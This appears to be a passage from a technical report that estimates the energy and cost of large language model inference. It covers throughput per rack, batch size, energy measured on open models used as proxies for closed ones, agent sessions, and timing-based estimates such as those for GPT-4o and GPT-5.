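An outsider needs the rack's power and hourly price to convert throughput into energy and money. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 1.87 kilowatts per chip, including its share of host processors, networking and cooling, or about 135 kilowatts for the 72-chip rack. It puts the cost at $1.86 per chip-hour for a very large cloud company that owns the hardware, and $4.00 at retail. The rack therefore costs about $134 an hour for such an owner, or $288 at retail.

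At 400,000 output tokens a second, the rack generates a million output tokens in 2.5 seconds. In that time, it uses 94 Wh and costs 9 cents to own or 20 cents to rent. These figures include processing the eight million input tokens that accompany each million output tokens in this example.

The last three rows below apply the same power and prices to measured results from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X*, scaled up to a full rack. Utilisation here counts only two FLOP per active parameter for each input and output token.

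| Case | Output tokens per second per rack | Utilisation | Wh per million output tokens | Chip cost, owned / rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, uncalibrated | 640,000 | 51% | 58 | $0.06 / $0.13 |
| Epoch AI, calibrated | 400,000 | 32% | 94 | $0.09 / $0.20 |
| Measured, 50 tokens/s per user | 105,000 | 8% | 356 | $0.35 / $0.76 |
| Measured, 74 tokens/s per user | 55,000 | 4% | 681 | $0.68 / $1.46 |
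| Measured, 99 tokens/s per user | 12,400 | 1% | 3,020 | $3.00 / $6.46 |

A million output tokens is 1,000 of these requests, so the measured energy per request ranges from 0.36 Wh at the slowest speed to 3 Wh at the fastest. For the same model and chip, the old assumption of 10% utilisation is fairly accurate at 50 tokens a second but wrong by a factor of about ten at 99.

The energy figures use *provisioned* power, the electricity the operator has to set aside for the rack. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns against comparing such figures with readings from the chips themselves, which leave out cooling and power delivery. Racks also rarely draw all the power set aside for them. If this one averaged 70% of its provisioned power, the share Epoch AI assumed for ChatGPT's servers, all the energy figures would fall by 30%.

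InferenceX uses random text and turns off prompt caching, so a provider whose customers keep returning to the same documents could do better than its benchmark results. But the conversion assumes the rack is always busy, and a provider also pays for racks that sit idle at night.

Moonshot AI's own price for Kimi K2.6 is hard to reconcile with the cheaper rows. The company charges $4.00 per million output tokens, which Epoch AI guesses is close to cost. In the calibrated model, chips cost 20 cents per million output tokens even at retail rental rates, and customers also pay for input tokens. Either Moonshot's margin is much larger than Epoch guesses or its chips produce far fewer tokens than the model implies. Older chips, idle hours and smaller batches could each explain part of the difference.

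### The trade-off between speed and cost

The cost per token of running a model on a given type of chip depends on the batch size the provider chooses. In the table above, raising the speed each user sees from 50 to 99 tokens a second makes each token more than eight times as expensive.

Erdil calculates such curves for several models on H100s rented at $2 an hour, searching over batch sizes and numbers of chips to find the fastest service at each cost. Spreading a model over more chips shortens the time spent reading weights, because each chip reads a smaller share. But the chips also have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes microseconds even when there is hardly any data to send. This delay grows with the number of chips, so past a certain point another chip adds more delay than it saves in reading time, and answers get slower.

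DeepSeek-V3 reaches its maximum speed on 14 H100s, which could deliver at most 215 tokens a second to one user with speculative decoding. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, reaches its maximum of 122 tokens a second on 48 chips. Both figures assume that the whole system serves one request at a time, which no provider would normally do.

To predict what providers would choose, Erdil assumes that a token's value to customers rises with the third or fourth power of its speed, an exponent picked to match market prices and speeds. Under this assumption, DeepSeek-V3 would run at 116 tokens a second on 54 chips with 247 users, at a chip cost of $1.10 per million tokens. The system would give up a little under half its maximum speed to serve hundreds of people instead of one.

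For models that use all their parameters for every token, Erdil finds that the fastest practical speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. If a Llama model with 8 billion parameters runs at 400 tokens a second, the rule predicts 135 for one with 70 billion and 56 for one with 405 billion, close to what the leading providers using Nvidia chips achieved. The rule also fits older results from Google, where the time per token rose from 4 to 32 milliseconds as its PaLM models grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters.

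The square-root rule works partly by luck. Erdil notes that its derivation ignores several things that should slow large models further, and that their effects seem to cancel out. The rule also magnifies errors when used to infer size from speed, because the estimated size varies with the inverse square of the speed. If a provider runs its model at two-thirds of the achievable speed, the model will look 2.25 times as large as it is.

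Faster memory helps less than expected from single-chip calculations. For short texts, Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by at most 20%, because communication between chips takes just as long. Erdil's full calculation assumes that chips sustain 75% of their rated bandwidth, compared with the 30% that Epoch AI fitted to its benchmark runs. Part of the difference arises because Epoch's figure includes the slowdown from communication between chips, which Erdil models separately.

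Commercial "fast modes" show the same trade-off. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues argue that serving fewer users at a time is enough to explain it, without the new hardware some users suspected. The Kimi measurements make that explanation plausible.

A "slow mode" would save much less. Once a large batch shares each read of the weights, each user still needs their own arithmetic and cache, and waiting longer doesn't reduce either. Pope told Dwarkesh that providers also have little reason to let a decoding step last longer than the chips take to read their whole memory once, since nothing in it needs reading twice. A GB200 chip, with 186 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, takes 23 milliseconds for one full read. Large-batch services therefore tend towards about 43 tokens a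 second per user before speculative decoding.

### What can be bounded for a closed model

These formulas give the minimum energy and cost for an assumed number of active parameters, number format and chip. For example, if a closed model has 100 billion active parameters and runs at 4 bits on a GB200 rack, processing 9,000 tokens, 8,000 of them input, would take at least 2.5 milliseconds of the rack's time, or 0.09 Wh at 135 kilowatts. Attention, memory delays and imperfect software can only add to that. Prompt caching can reduce it, however. If the provider has already stored the input tokens, it has to process only the other 1,000, and the minimum falls to about 0.01 Wh.

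When batches are large, total parameters affect the estimate less than the size of the cache does, because many users share each reading of the weights. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token of context because its attention mechanism compresses what it stores. Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, needs about 360 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. If Kimi had a cache like Mistral's, even stored at 8 bits, reading it would take 2.7 milliseconds per user instead of 0.5. The rack would then never reach its computing limit, and the uncalibrated formula would give at most about 376,000 output tokens a second instead of 667,000.

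With long inputs, reading the cache can be the largest part of the cost. Erdil calculates that at 100,000 tokens of context, reading Mistral Large 2's cache costs $6.06 per million output tokens on rented H100s, before any other work. DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache, would cost about a sixth as much. An outsider estimating the cost of a closed coding agent has to guess which kind of attention it uses, and a wrong guess could affect the estimate more than a factor-of-two error in its parameter count.

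The way chips are linked can also change how many tokens each one processes. SemiAnalysis compared the GB200 rack with the B200, a closely related chip that Nvidia links in groups of eight. At 64 tokens a second per user, each chip in the rack processed 2.4 times as many tokens of Kimi as a B200 did. At 103 tokens a second the two were almost equal, because the smaller batches no longer benefited from spreading the experts over so many chips. The choice between the two chips therefore matters much more for a slow service than for a fast one.

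## Energy measured on open models and carried over to closed ones

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model and measure the electricity it uses, which replaces most of the assumptions in these formulas with data. Applying these measurements to ChatGPT or Claude is harder, because a researcher has to argue that the closed model resembles the open one used as its *proxy*.

Willison recounts that reporters at MIT Technology Review turned to Meta's Llama models for energy figures after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic refused to provide useful ones. The 8-billion-parameter version used 114 joules (0.03 Wh) per response, and the 405-billion-parameter version used 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh). The second figure is 59 times the first, so any conclusion about ChatGPT's energy use depends almost entirely on which Llama model one chooses as a proxy.

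AI Energy Score, a scheme from Hugging Face and Salesforce that rates models from one to five stars, lets companies submit closed models for testing through a secure process. These tests could have made proxies unnecessary, but closed providers had yet to submit any model they run for customers, according to Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?*.

### A simulation of 10,000 queries

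Oviedo and colleagues didn't run any models themselves. They took benchmark speeds for five open models on Nvidia servers, each with eight H100s (ten for DeepSeek-R1), and converted them to energy:

energy in Wh = PUE × server power in kW × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)

Dividing the output tokens by the server's tokens per second gives the server time for one answer, and the 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The full equation also divides by an efficiency factor, which is 1 in the main estimate and higher when modeling future improvements.

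| Input | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Server power | Centred on 70% of the maximum (10.2 kW for eight H100s); nine in ten draws between 40% and 90% |
| PUE | Nine in ten draws between 1.05 and 1.40 |
| Input length | 500 tokens |
| Output length, ordinary query | Median 300 tokens, middle half 129 to 618 |
| Output length, long query | Median 5,000 tokens, middle half 2,040 to 9,717 |
| Tokens per second | A curve fitted to the benchmarks, which depends on input and output length |

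They drew 10,000 random combinations of output length, power and PUE and calculated the energy for each. To represent a leading commercial model, they pooled the results for DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra 253B, the three open models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median for ordinary queries was 0.31 Wh, with an interquartile range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. For long queries, which stand in for reasoning models, the median was 3.91 Wh, with an interquartile range of 2.15 to 7.05 Wh.

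With a PUE of 1.2 and power of 7.1 kilowatts, 0.31 Wh for 300 tokens implies that the server generates about 2,300 tokens a second, or around 290 per chip. Epoch AI's GPT-4o calculation gives 500 per chip. The two estimates of energy per query are nearly equal only because Epoch assumed a longer answer. Per token, Oviedo and colleagues' figure is about 1.7 times Epoch's.

The long-query figure is probably too low. The benchmarks covered outputs of up to 4,000 tokens. Beyond that, the simulation holds the speed constant, but real servers slow down as the cache grows. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation also isn't suited to very long inputs, so it is little help in estimating the energy used by an agent that reads a whole code base.

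They use these three models as proxies because, they argue, models above 200 billion parameters match popular open models in size and are a reasonable range for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sizes of those two closed models are themselves guesses by outsiders. But total size is a poor guide to energy even among the three proxies. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and Llama 405B uses all 405 billion, yet DeepSeek-R1 has the higher median energy use, at 0.63 Wh against 0.39 Wh.

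The likely reason is that the hardware kept batches small. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1's weights fill 671 of the 800 gigabytes of memory on ten H100s, which leaves little room for users' caches. A large provider would spread the model over many more chips and use less energy per answer. Since two of the three medians are above 0.31 Wh, Nemotron's must be below it. Using DeepSeek-R1 alone as the proxy for GPT-4o would have doubled the estimate.

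### Why tests without batching come out higher

AI Energy Score and the IEA report much higher figures for the same open models because they leave out batching and the software that providers use to speed up inference. The ML.ENERGY benchmark comes closer to commercial conditions. Its team includes Mosharaf Chowdhury of the University of Michigan, who uses the university's servers to calculate the electricity demand of open models (Michigan Engineering, 2026).

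The table gives watt-hours per query. Oviedo and colleagues converted the measurements to H100s and 8-bit precision where they could.

| Model | Oviedo and colleagues' median | ML.ENERGY | Without batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.01 (AI Energy Score) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 | 0.21 | |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1.25 (IEA) |
| DeepSeek-R1, ordinary query | 0.63 | | 2.25 (IEA) |
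| DeepSeek-R1, long query | 10.6 | 20.9 | |

Oviedo and colleagues claim that such tests overestimate energy by a factor of 4 to about 20, based on dividing the last column by the first. The two actual measurements of Llama 70B differ by even more, a factor of 25, partly because AI Energy Score reports an average and ML.ENERGY a median.

Batching greatly reduces the energy per answer, as arithmetic for Llama 70B shows. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, and an H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second. Each token requires reading all the weights, which takes 0.042 chip-seconds, so a 300-token answer takes about 13. If the chip draws 500 watts, an answer for a single user consumes 1.8 Wh, close to the 1.72 Wh that AI Energy Score measured before the conversion to 8 bits. With 30 users in a batch, each read produces a token for all of them, so each answer's share falls to 0.06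 Wh, plus some energy for arithmetic and caches.

The batched figures are the better guide for a service as busy as ChatGPT. The unbatched ones may suit a hospital or university department that runs its own model for a few dozen staff, because its server often has only one request to process.

The simulation doesn't match ML.ENERGY especially well either. It should give higher numbers, since it covers the whole server and cooling while most of the measurements cover only the chips. Its figures are about twice the measured ones for the two Llama models, but only about half the measured one for Mixtral. Adding the energy used by the rest of the server and cooling to the Mixtral measurement would widen that gap.

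The DeepSeek-R1 results are closer than they look because ML.ENERGY's answers averaged 11,287 tokens, well above the simulation's. ML.ENERGY also measured the model on the newer B200 chip and got 7.45 Wh, which Oviedo and colleagues multiplied by 2.8 to represent an H100. Because 2.8 is a ratio of speeds and a B200 draws more power than an H100, the conversion probably overstates the H100's energy use.

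### From one query to a billion

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries take 0.73 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Their median of 0.31 watt-hours (Wh) per query, multiplied by a billion, gives only 0.31 GWh. Their total includes a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand through the day, spare servers and networking. Dividing by that factor leaves a mean of 0.56 Wh per query, 1.8 times the median.

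Most of the difference comes from answer length. The simulation draws output lengths from an exponential distribution, in which short answers are common and a few are very long. The mean of an exponential distribution is 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 430. Differences between the three models and variation in power and PUE account for the remaining factor of about 1.25.

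If a tenth of the queries are long, the total rises to 1.7 GWh. The mean is about 1.3 Wh per query without the overhead factor, and the long queries use around 60% of the electricity.

All eight of the paper's contributors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and rents out the servers that run them. They warn policymakers against "alarmist claims" drawn from narrow benchmarks. Their inputs are public and can be checked, and I see no sign that they skewed the central estimate. The framing is more favourable in places. For example, they calculate that ten billion queries a day would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year, which they call manageable, but that figure depends on efficiency gains that cut energy use by more than half. Without those gains, their baseline is 2.7 terawatt-hours, or 6.2 if a tenth of the queries are long.

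### CLEER

Boris Gamazaychikov, then head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that closed providers were "serving up a total black box". Masley objected in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* that outsiders know enough about the systems and machines OpenAI uses to set reasonable upper limits. According to Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Gamazaychikov founded Sustainable AI Group with Sasha Luccioni, formerly of Hugging Face. In September 2026 the group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which estimates the energy use of closed models.

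Sustainable AI Group divides the method into testing, mapping, projection and distribution. For the testing, it ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs covering 425 million tokens. It varied the hardware, the batch size, the serving software and the way it split each model across chips. This answers the main criticism of AI Energy Score, a project of the two companies where CLEER's founders used to work.

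In the mapping step, the group matches each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is closest. Saporiti describes this as a match on speed. The projection step then places the closed model on the power curves that the group measured for those open models.

SemiAnalysis' Kimi benchmarks suggest that energy per output token can rise steeply with speed. It increased more than eightfold between 50 and 99 tokens a second per user. A closed model matched to Kimi would be assigned Kimi's energy figure at the closed model's own speed. Judging by the method's name, the fourth step expresses the result as a range.

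The Sustainable AI Group dashboard combines these per-token estimates with sample chat and agent sessions derived from public conversations, server logs and records of coding agents. Its estimates include the energy used by host computers, idle machines, cooling and power distribution. Its default PUE is 1.45, the average for US data centres. Google reports 1.09, so using the default adds a third to the estimate for a data centre as efficient as Google's.

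The group's main findings are ratios, which it states without error ranges:

| Comparison | Ratio of estimated energy |
|---|---|
| Most and least energy-intensive models, same task | More than 30 |
| Higher tiers (Opus, Pro, Sol) and lighter tiers (Haiku, Flash, Terra), on average | Nearly 4 |
| Typical agent session and typical chat session, same model | 27 |
| Heavy agent session and typical chat session, same model | More than 100 |

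Some of these results are more reliable than others. Errors that affect every model equally, such as a wrong PUE, cancel out in a ratio, but an error in matching one closed model to its proxy does not. If the estimates for two models could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, their ratio could be off by a factor of four. A spread of more than 30-fold would still indicate a large difference, though the true figure might be 10-fold or 100-fold.

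The fourfold gap between tiers is an average over many models, so random matching errors partly cancel. But companies may serve their lighter models in smaller batches to speed up responses, which would raise those models' energy use and make the true gap smaller than a comparison of sizes suggests. The agent ratio is the most reliable of these figures because it has the same model on both sides, so any error in that model's proxy largely cancels.

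CLEER also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. Companies may be using their efficiency gains to run bigger models. The method may also partly explain the result. It matches closed models to proxies by speed, so it would miss some of the savings if newer closed models run on more efficient chips than their proxies did.

The group estimated the energy use of Google's models differently because Google runs Gemini on its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), whose electricity use the group could not measure directly. It started from the chip energy that Google has disclosed for a Gemini prompt and scaled it using Gemini's observed performance, the TPUs' published power characteristics and assumptions about how Google deploys them. Comparisons between Gemini and Claude in the dashboard therefore mix two methods. Saporiti reports that Anthropic's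 models come out highest, but some of the gap between them and Google's could come from the difference in method.

The group also calibrates the GPU-based estimates against company disclosures. That should improve the estimates, but their agreement with those disclosures therefore isn't independent evidence that the method works. Saporiti notes that the October 2026 data also lacked GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon, then the leading models from OpenAI and Google.

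Sustainable AI Group has a commercial interest in the results because it offers businesses model-specific energy factors and plans to sell, or at least provide, a data feed for carbon accounting software. A finding that the choice of model changes energy use thirtyfold makes such data look valuable. However, the group publishes its dataset for non-commercial use, and a provider that dislikes its estimate can refute it with real measurements. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) that the group hopes companies will do so.

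### Agent sessions

An agent uses much more energy than a chat because it calls the model again at every step and sends its accumulated context each time. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an August 2026 article in The Climate Brink by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, gives an unusually detailed record of his own heavy use. Over eight weeks, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens.

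Hausfather's central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. The per-prompt figure is roughly 600 times Google's 0.24 Wh for a median chat prompt. CLEER's ratio is only 27, mainly because it compares whole sessions, and a chat session can contain several questions. Hausfather compares all the work that follows one typed instruction with a single chat prompt. Hausfather also set the agents unusually large tasks.

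About 96% of the tokens were *cache reads*, earlier context that the model retrieved from its KV cache. The text that Hausfather saw made up 0.4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much energy a cache read uses. Hausfather assumed 10% of the energy of a fresh input token, the same as the ratio between Anthropic's prices for the two, and tried 1% and 25% as limits. Cache reads use more than twice as much energy as all the new input at 10%, about a quarter as much at 1%, and nearly seven times as much at 25%.

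Hausfather ran the token counts through three published methods and got estimates between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours. The methods have more in common than that range suggests. Simon Couch's method derives its energy per token from Epoch AI's work and another infers energy from prices, but both use a ratio of about 10% for cached tokens.

In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* (2026), the software developer Hadley Wickham tries a purer version of the proxy method. The proxy is Kimi K3 running on a server with eight Nvidia GB300 chips, each of which processes about 6,000 tokens a second in SemiAnalysis' benchmarks. With a PUE of 1.25 and the server 75% busy, Wickham gets 0.14 kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

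That figure seems to count idle power twice. Wickham adds 10% to the server's full-load draw of 15.9 kilowatts to allow for idling, then divides by the smaller number of tokens that a partly idle server produces. But a server that is 75% busy draws less than its full load, about 13.1 kilowatts on Wickham's assumptions. Using that draw gives 0.10 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. To extend the estimate to closed models, Wickham assumes that energy rises in proportion to price, which CLEER's results contradict in about one comparison in five.

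Dividing each of these estimates by its token count makes them easier to compare. The figures for Couch and for Masley's calculator come from The Climate Brink.

| Estimate | Tokens | Energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
| Couch, median session | 592,000 | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Wickham, about six months | 6.0 billion | 1,200 kWh | 200 |
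| Masley's calculator, one session | 100,000 | 459 Wh | 4,590 |

The first three figures are within a factor of four of each other. The last is so far from them that it is almost certainly based on a different token count, perhaps one that leaves out cache reads. Different patterns of use can't explain an 87-fold gap in energy per token, although Hausfather attributes the disagreement between published figures to them.

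Energy figures for agents are hard to use without a token count and a statement of which tokens it includes. *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) recommends that developers report energy per token and the number of tokens an agent consumes on standard tasks, since two agents that use the same model can need very different numbers of calls to it.

### How alike the proxy and the closed model are

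Even when an open model is a perfect proxy for a closed one, the energy estimate can be far off. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share the same underlying design, and ML.ENERGY measured both on B200 chips. V3 used 3.32 Wh for answers that averaged 8,968 tokens, and R1 used 7.45 Wh for answers that averaged 11,287. R1 therefore used 1.8 times as much energy per thousand tokens (0.66 Wh against 0.37 Wh), although any matching method would treat the two models as equivalent.

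Even if an outsider knew the model was Kimi and measured its speed exactly, an estimate of chip time based on matching speeds could still be off by a factor of 2.4, given the gap between the GB200 rack and the B200 in SemiAnalysis' tests.

A slow answer can also come from either a large model, which raises energy per token, or a large batch, which lowers it. Knowing the hardware would help, but Anthropic, for instance, has said that it uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so even a proxy with a design like Claude's may have been measured on a different kind of chip from the one running Claude.

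Providers have also had time to improve on the servers in the 2025 simulation. Oviedo and colleagues list three groups of changes that companies had already begun to adopt and estimate the effect of each alone on their 0.31 Wh median. Better chips and data centres would lower it to 0.16 Wh, better serving software to 0.11 Wh and more efficient models to 0.08 Wh. In their cautious example, a provider that combined modest versions of all three would use about an eighth as much energy, or 0.04 Wh. Closed models may have grown since, which would raise energy use.

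An open model used as a proxy for a closed coding agent also needs a matching attention design. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), which estimates the energy of coding agents from their token records, assumes that closed models store their caches as Meta's Llama 3 models do. A model shaped like Llama 3 70B stores about 330 kilobytes per token of context, while Kimi K2.6 stores 35. If a closed model compresses its cache as well as Kimi does, the estimate overstates the cache data it reads at each step by a factor of more than nine.

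*Re-Reading Is Not Free* cautions that none of its proxies establishes how the closed systems run. Its stated range covers uncertainty about model size but not about hardware, attention design, number format or model-specific shortcuts. Its check on batch size can understate the effect, because batch size changes only the part of the calculation that covers infrastructure. Raising the assumed batch size from 16 to 64 lowers the total only from 105.0 to 102.4 kilowatt-hours, but on real chips batch size can change the energy per token severalfold.

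Sometimes the user can't tell which closed model needs a proxy. Coding agents hand parts of a task to other agents, and the records behind that estimate omit the name of the model that did the work for 82 of 106 hand-offs.

The most direct test of the proxy step uses models with public weights that are also sold through an API, as some of Mistral's are. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) measured time and energy for Mistral models on local hardware, timed the same models through the API, and found that the two sets of times corresponded. This is encouraging for using response time as a stand-in for energy, but the test was easier than it would be for GPT or Claude, because the researchers knew which model they were timing and nobody outside those companies does.

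They also had no power measurements from Mistral's servers, so they inferred the energy use of the API models from response times. But a response can take the same time whether eight or eighty requests share the chips. Mistral could resolve this uncertainty for its own models by publishing the power draw and token throughput of the servers behind its API.

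## Timing closed models through their public interfaces

Anyone with an account can time a closed model. The *time to first token* is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the start of the answer. It includes the network trip, any wait in a queue, and prefill. The number of tokens that arrive each second after that is the decoding speed. CLEER uses such speeds to choose an open model as a proxy. A more direct method multiplies the response time by the power of the server that probably produced the answer.

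### From seconds to watt-hours

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, took speeds for 30 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, and converted them to energy. Slightly simplified, their formula is:

energy in Wh = (seconds to first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × server watts ÷ batch size × PUE ÷ 3,600

They assumed that GPT-4o ran in Microsoft's data centres, with a PUE of 1.12, on Nvidia servers that hold eight H100 or H200 chips and can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts. They also assumed that the chips drew 45 to 60% of their maximum power, that the rest of the server drew 50% of its maximum, and that eight requests shared each server. Each request then accounts for about 650 watts, or about 730 watts after multiplying by the PUE.

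The table gives their results in watt-hours for three prompt sizes.

| Model | 100 tokens in, 300 out | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 10,000 in, 1,500 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 1.42 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.10 | 3.56 | 11.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.51 | 9.13 | 13.84 |
| o3 | 7.03 | 21.41 | 39.22 |

GPT-4o's 0.42 Wh corresponds to an answer that took about two seconds at 730 watts. The stated margin of 0.13 Wh covers variation in speed but not in batch size, which is fixed at eight. Jegham and colleagues chose eight because most models start answering within a second, which earlier studies associate with batches of 4 to 16. According to their sensitivity test, a batch of four would raise the GPT-4o figure to about 0.76 Wh and a batch of 16 would lower it to about 0.24 Wh. Even that range looks narrow, because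 users in SemiAnalysis' Kimi tests still received 64 tokens a second when the system was handling about 1,200 requests.

The energy estimates in the two Llama rows differ only because the services that Artificial Analysis tested ran at different speeds. Both models have 70 billion parameters and the same design, and the calculation assumes the same hardware for both. The estimate for Llama 3.1 is still more than four times the estimate for Llama 3.3 for a short prompt, and seven times for a long one.

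DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough check against a measurement. The ML.ENERGY benchmark's figure for the same model on B200 chips works out at 0.11 Wh for 300 tokens, about a thirtieth of the 3.51 Wh in the table. Older chips and a wider energy boundary could plausibly explain a factor of five or six. Much of the rest may come from large batches, because they slow each answer and the formula gives a higher energy estimate for slower answers.

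GPT-4o mini raises the same problem. It was slower than GPT-4o although it is presumably smaller, so Jegham and colleagues inferred that it ran on older A100 chips. A statistical test supported this inference by finding a significant difference in estimated energy between OpenAI's and Microsoft's versions. But the test held batch size fixed, so it could show that the two services ran at different speeds but not why. OpenAI could also have been serving GPT-4o mini in larger batches, in which case it would use less energy per answer than GPT-4o.

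Jegham and colleagues have since compared their estimate of 0.42 Wh with the 0.34 Wh that Altman gave for a ChatGPT query. As with Epoch AI's GPT-4o estimate, the agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm the inputs behind the estimate.

### One user or 256

Suppose a server with eight H100s draws 7.1 kilowatts, 70% of its maximum, and a user receives a 300-token answer at 60 tokens a second. The answer takes five seconds, during which the server uses 9.9 watt-hours. The user's share depends on how many other people the server is answering at the same speed.

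| Requests sharing the server | Energy per answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 Wh |
| 8 | 1.2 Wh |
| 32 | 0.31 Wh |
| 256 | 0.04 Wh |

Users can't distinguish these cases by timing the model, and all of them are physically possible. With 256 users, the server would have to generate 15,360 tokens a second, which eight H100s could do at 30% utilisation for a model with up to about 77 billion active parameters. With one user, a much larger model could run at the same speed per user.

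In practice the gap is somewhat smaller, because a server handling one request draws less power than a full one. But power rises far more slowly than the number of requests. In the sensitivity test for GPT-4o, increasing the batch size from 4 to 16 raised the chips' assumed power draw only from 40–55% of the maximum to 55–70%.

Batching also has diminishing returns. *EnergyLens* (Palladino, Palermo et al., 2026) found that energy per request for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell steeply at first but levelled off well before 50 simultaneous requests. On other models and chips it levels off at larger batch sizes, and outsiders don't know where this happens for GPT or Claude.

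Response time and energy per answer can move in opposite directions. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026) measured Phi-3, a small open model, writing one answer to a question and then eight answers in a single batch on the same type of chip. The single answer took 5.1 seconds and the batch took 8.9, but the energy per answer fell from 631 joules to 161. Someone who timed the answers and assumed a constant share of the server's power would have concluded that energy per answer rose 76%, when it fell by about 75%.

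The same thing can happen during busy hours. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, sent an early Anthropic model more and more requests in parallel and found response times rose by up to a factor of two. If the response time doubled, an energy estimate based on timing would also double for the same answer. But some of the extra time may be spent waiting in a queue, which takes no computation, and fuller batches may reduce the energy used per answer.

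Tools that estimate energy for closed models assume a batch size. EcoLogits, an open tool, assumes 64, eight times the figure Jegham and colleagues use. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* compared EcoLogits with its own method on the same coding-agent records, and their central estimates differed by a factor of 25. The treatment of input probably matters more than batch size here, because EcoLogits bases its estimate of GPU energy on output tokens, and coding agents mostly process input.

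Providers know their batch sizes, but their power meters read only the total energy, so they still have to decide how to divide it among the requests in a batch. *JouleShare* (2026) replayed different subsets of requests to measure how much energy each one added, and found that splitting the total by token count was unreliable. That error is probably small compared with an outsider's uncertainty over whether 8 or 256 requests shared the server.

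### The GPT-5 estimate

In August 2025, many news sites reported that GPT-5 could use up to 40 Wh per answer. The number came from the same Rhode Island lab, via an article in *The Guardian*. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher*, the lab estimated an average of 18.35 Wh for a 1,000-token response, with 40 Wh at the top of the range. The lab again multiplied response time by estimated power, assuming H100 or H200 servers in Microsoft's data centres.

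If the lab kept its GPT-4o settings, with eight requests per server and about 730 watts per request, an 18.35 Wh response took about 90 seconds and a 40 Wh response about 200 seconds. Response times recorded elsewhere make the 18.35 Wh average plausible, though rather high. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when used to control a building's ventilation, took 45 seconds to respond on average and 94 at most. At 730 watts, those times correspond to 9 and 19 Wh.

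The model probably spent most of that time on hidden reasoning. In *ExecRetrieval* (2026), the later GPT-5.4 averaged 7,649 tokens per request at its high reasoning setting, and users could see only about 1,300 of them. The median response took 99 seconds, or 20 Wh by the same arithmetic. Reasoning tokens take computation too, so a reasoning model's answer should use several times as much energy as a GPT-4o answer of the same visible length.

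The absolute size of the estimate is much less certain. If 64 requests shared the server instead of eight, and the server drew 70% of its maximum power, a 90-second response would use about 3 Wh.

Tom's Hardware warns that the estimate would be wrong if OpenAI used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which it describes as up to four times as fast. The lab timed real responses, so its measurements already include any gain in speed, and a chip four times as fast wouldn't simply cut the estimate to a quarter. The error would be in the assumed power and the number of users who share it.

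Another weakness of the claim that GPT-5 uses over eight times as much energy as its predecessor is that the ratio depends on which figure is used for the predecessor. The claim compares 18.35 Wh for GPT-5 with 2.12 Wh for GPT-4. An early version of Jegham and colleagues' paper gives 6.5 Wh for GPT-4 at the same answer length, which would make the ratio less than three. It also gives 1.2 Wh for GPT-4o, which would make the ratio about 15.

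The largest number in the coverage was 45 gigawatt-hours a day for all of ChatGPT, or a constant 1.9 gigawatts. It comes from multiplying the 18 Wh average by 2.5 billion daily requests, which assumes that every request gets a 1,000-token answer from GPT-5. Many ChatGPT requests are short questions that need little or no reasoning, so the total is almost certainly too high even if the per-answer estimate is right.

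### Mistral models, timed locally and through the API

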